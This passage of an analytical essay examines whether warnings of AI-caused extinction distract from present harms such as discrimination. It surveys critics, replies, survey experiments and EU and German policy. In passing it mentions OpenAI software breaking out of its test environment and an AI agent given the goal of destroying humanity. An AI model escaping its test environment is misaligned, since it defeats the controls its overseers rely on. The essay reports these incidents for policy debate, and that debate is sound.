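It is also a lot to expect newspaper readers to leave motives out of the discussion, as von Wendt wished. Most of them cannot judge an argument about instrumental goals for themselves, and the CAIS statement listed its signatories without including such an argument, so it was reasonable to ask what the signatories stood to gain. The same question applies to the sceptics. LeCun, who had not signed, worked for Meta, and Kersting, who feared that the open letters were drawing attention away from current problems, told the journalists at the briefing that he was an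 investor in Aleph Alpha.

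## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lobo's charge depends on whether talk of extinction makes it harder to deal with the damage AI already does. Many critics said in 2023 that it does. Written out in full, their argument runs as follows:

- The public and politicians have only limited attention and effort to give to AI.
- Talk of extinction takes a large share of both.
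- That share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- Extinction scenarios are speculative, whereas researchers have documented present harms.
- Talk of extinction therefore leaves present harms less regulated than they would otherwise be, for the sake of a danger that may not exist.

The objection assumes that the attention given to extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms. Critics usually leave this assumption out, but the argument fails without it. An editor who drops an article on extinction may replace it with one on discriminatory hiring software, or with one on an unrelated subject such as football.

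Researchers could test the claims about attention by counting articles, hours of parliamentary debate or research grants. Whether extinction is speculative is partly a matter of judgement, because people who agree on every fact about today's systems can still disagree about how far to trust an argument about future ones. If extinction is speculative, being distracted by it would be a mistake, but that doesn't show that anyone is distracted. Someone who thinks extinction likely could accept that present harms lose attention and still think the focus on extinction is justified.

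The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in one version of the objection, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did raise investment, present harms would not necessarily be neglected, since companies have their own reasons to worry about harms that damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms.

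### Who made the objection

The objection is older than the CAIS statement. On 15 May 2023, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to Hinton's warnings and the pause letter in *No need to wait for the future*, writing that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI". Their examples included recruitment software that favours men because it has learned that most computer experts are men, and ChatGPT's false programming answers, which the website StackOverflow had to ban.

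Sandra Wachter repeated the argument when the CAIS statement came out. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Professor Says AI Threat Is Bias, Discrimination, Environmental Impact*, a summary of a Bloomberg report of 31 May, she said that a "Terminator scenario" that might or might not happen in a couple of hundred years was completely sidelining problems such as job losses. She added that present harms can be measured.

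That is only partly true of her own example, the water that data centres use for cooling, which is a real and present harm but hard to quantify. She and Mittelstadt had put the figure at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre, but PYMNTS printed 360 gallons, almost certainly by mistake. They had also admitted that nobody could be sure of AI's environmental impact, because the necessary data was not public.

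In late June, the journal Nature published the best-known English version of this objection, an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In the German-speaking countries, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich that examines the social effects of automated systems, made the objection most fully. Its statement, from spring 2023, refers to the pause letter, not the CAIS statement. The organisation's founder, Matthias Spielkamp, said that horror scenarios "are designed to distract us" from dangerous effects that need action at once. This is harder to prove than a claim about effect alone, because it also accuses people of intending to distract. Talk of extinction could distract people even if everyone who engages in it is sincere, and a deliberate attempt to distract could fail.

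AlgorithmWatch also said it wanted lawmakers to pay attention to discrimination, breaches of privacy, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, energy use, and the concentration of the market in a few companies. It wanted the AI Act to hold the developers of general-purpose systems responsible, not just the businesses that build products on top of them. Angela Müller, who headed the Swiss office, said that a six-month pause would do nothing about the harm these systems had already begun to cause.

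Kristian Kersting made the objection at Science Media Center Germany's December 2023 briefing. He said the open letters had treated a hypothetical AGI as if it mattered as much as climate change, though nobody discusses asteroid strikes that way. He was a little afraid that people were increasingly doing this to distract or to throw *Nebelkerzen* (smoke grenades). He preferred to work on current problems at the research conferences devoted to them. Even so, he thought it reasonable to start asking "what if?", and he supported regulation.

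Jessica Heesen criticised researchers more than newspapers. She saw no sign that OpenAI's alignment project was connected to the established field of computer science concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency. OpenAI defined the problems itself and treated them as a matter of better machine learning, which left out questions ethicists normally ask about a technology, such as who benefits and who suffers. Heesen was describing one way present harms could be overlooked, although she was criticising OpenAI's idea of alignment rather than extinction warnings as such.

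Neither of the other two panellists fully shared the objection. Holger Hoos shared Kersting's priorities but did not want researchers to leave AGI aside. Marcus Liwicki, of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, wanted people to think about energy use and to remain critical of AI systems' output. He did not claim that talk of extinction prevented either.

The moderator, Bastian Zimmermann, said that people had often made the objection around the time of the open letters. By December he thought the public debate had matured enough for journalists to discuss superintelligence without reproaching themselves for obscuring other problems. He thought those problems remained, and that the market power of a few companies and their lack of accountability had in part worsened.

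The position of Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology in Hamburg and a member of the German Ethics Council, is harder to determine. The University of Hamburg announced that she would join the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Raúl Rojas in a DW discussion on 8 June 2023 about whether machines were "poised to take control". The announcement does not include her views, but she explained them that autumn to the foreign-policy journal Internationale Politik in *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023) ("AI is a very conservative instrument").

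Simon told the journal that she worried less about AI developing a life of its own than about people who put immature technology on the market for profit and leave others to deal with the consequences. She considered discrimination the greatest danger. Systems that predict who will repay a loan or commit a crime learn from old data, so they perpetuate old injustices. She had felt some sympathy for the pause letter, but called the May statement "a great annoyance". She said the people who had put ChatGPT on the market were now acting as if AI were a force of nature and not their own product. Both Simon and her interviewers mistakenly treated the May statement as a second call for a pause.

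Her complaint is therefore mainly about responsibility, and closer to the motive objection. One could build a distraction argument from her remarks, since people who think of AI as a force of nature may forget to ask who released it, but she did not say in the interview that talk of extinction takes attention away from discrimination.

Some other critics attacked only the plausibility of extinction. In a July column, *KI-Alarmismus zwischen Spekulation und Selbstüberhöhung* ("AI alarmism between speculation and self-aggrandisement"), the Stuttgart AI ethicist Hagendorff (2023) called for more realism. According to the column's teaser, existential risks had come to the foreground without objective justification, which implies that they were getting too much attention but not that present harms were getting too little as a result. In *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* ("Between power and myth"), published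 in December, Rehak (2023) examined the stories people tell about AI. According to a summary in the computer scientists' magazine FIfF-Kommunikation (2024), he argued that humanity should expect neither rescue by a good AI nor extinction by an evil superintelligence, but that society is changing in other ways.

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, took a similar view in an interview with the Austrian magazine Profil, *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) ("… then we are at the mercy of the machines"). She called some consequences of AI "apocalyptic" but did not believe that computers would soon wipe out humanity. She said that none of the prominent people warning of superintelligence had explained what in their data pointed to it.

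It was reasonable to ask for such evidence, but the distinction between speculative and documented dangers has since become less sharp. Kersting did not expect to see AGI in his lifetime, whereas Bitkom considered it plausible in the 2030s or earlier. OpenAI's software breaking out of its test environment was a small but documented loss of control, although the software was not a superintelligence.

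### The replies

Hendrycks answered the objection on Twitter the day CAIS published the statement. He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as urgent risks, and wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, a report by the American radio network NPR published by Michigan Public, also quoted his view that it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

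It is possible to worry about both extinction and discrimination, just as governments manage pandemics and road safety at the same time. But the critics' claim is about what happens in practice, and a society that can deal with both problems won't necessarily do so. This argument also applies better to a whole society than to a single newsroom or funding committee, which has to choose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers face tighter resources.

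Hoos noted that NASA employs people to study asteroid strikes, and he thought it wise for some AI researchers to study AGI in the same way, as long as the subject did not dominate public debate. He thus accepted that attention is limited, and the dispute becomes one about how much of it AGI should get. A few dozen specialists would take little away from work on discrimination, but front-page coverage in many countries could take more.

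Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, start from the same point as Hendrycks. On the book's website, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* answers that the world is big enough for several issues, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not want anyone to ignore the others. It then argues that superintelligence is unusually pressing. Investors are putting tens of billions of dollars into AI, but not into supervirus weapons, and AI brings wealth and power up to an unknown threshold at which, they believe, it kills everyone. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school.

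Anyone who believed that would want governments to spend far more effort on superintelligence than on most other problems. The reply is therefore slightly at odds with the phrase "multiple issues". It disputes critics' view that the danger is small, but leaves open how much attention other harms would lose.

Huw Price, the philosopher in Bonn and Cambridge who signed the CAIS statement, made a more general argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He responded to the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about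 one in 100.

Seven people died on Challenger. Extinction would kill eight billion, over a billion times as many, so on a simple count of deaths the tolerable probability would have to be over a billion times smaller. Price proposes a less strict standard as a very crude upper limit, that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He also considers the objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block any project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the problem does not arise here, because the probabilities that AI experts mention are far from tiny.

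Price's rule is a good answer to critics who dismiss extinction without estimating how likely they are to be wrong, but it is weaker against the distraction objection, because it helps decide which risks to take seriously, not how much time each should get. He acknowledges that time and money are finite, and thinks this is a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, partly because decisions about today's technology can limit people's later choices.

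In July 2023 the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published the policy paper *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert 2023), which maps unreliable systems, deliberate misuse and systemic risks in a single scheme. Its introduction mentions both an AI-generated livestream full of hate speech and an experiment in which someone gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

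The best direct evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

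Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, with short introductions. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be.

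If the distraction objection holds for individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in scale points. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

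| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
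| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers somewhat more worried about existential risks. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive, though only one is significant. If anything, reading about extinction seems to have made some people warier of AI in general. In every group, participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

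The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which is larger than the effect on existential risks measured on the same ten-point scale and only just misses statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce the drop, but its design was different. Half the participants in the second study were British, and all participants in that study rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while those in the third were all American and rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than the title of their paper.

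The experiments also cannot test the objection's claim that the risks compete for limited news space and political time. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a front page has room for only one lead story and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, which forces a choice, but the article reports effects only for the separate ratings.

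Five headlines are also very little exposure, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of extinction warnings. The participants were American and British, so the results may not hold for readers of Der Spiegel or the NZZ.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It adds that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers more vivid, but that this effect still needs testing. Heesen had made a similar point at the briefing, where she said the real danger lay in humanising AI and portraying it as a monster.

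### What governments did

According to the Nature editorial, the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". European legislation gives little support to the strongest reading of that claim. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, months after von der Leyen echoed the extinction warning. The law bans practices such as social scoring and regulates AI in areas such as recruitment and credit. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, as AlgorithmWatch had demanded, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks.

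The AI Act could have passed even if the extinction warnings distracted lawmakers, because the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, long before ChatGPT, and the Parliament had already prepared much of its position when CAIS published the statement. Without the warnings, the law might have protected people better or less well against discrimination, but nobody can know which.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, repeats the objection, naming algorithmic bias and data privacy among the neglected issues. It argues that money from the movement concerned with existential risk has influenced research and politics, but it also says that the mood later turned. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, whereas the French invited governments to an AI Action Summit. If talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from present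 harms, those harms should have received more attention once such talk faded. A count of articles and parliamentary questions from those years could show whether they did.

Germany later acted on the risk that AI could endanger humanity. On 9 June 2026 the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced a national AI safety institute, which the National Security Council had approved the day before. Its tasks include protecting against cyberattacks and making sure that AI models do not become dangerous for humanity. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the institute would follow the British model, test new AI systems quickly and advise the government. It was to start as a virtual institute without a permanent site.

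Germany thus created an institute for severe risks after the EU had passed a law that covers many present harms, which fits Hendrycks's "yes/and". The immediate impetus was also at least partly concrete. Anthropic had warned that its model Claude Mythos could find weaknesses in operating systems, and the German government initially had no access to it. A defender of the distraction objection could still point out that the tasks DPA lists for the institute do not include discrimination or working conditions. Whether work on those problems received fewer resources as a result depends on where the institute's money and staff come from, and on how much Germany spends on enforcing the AI Act.
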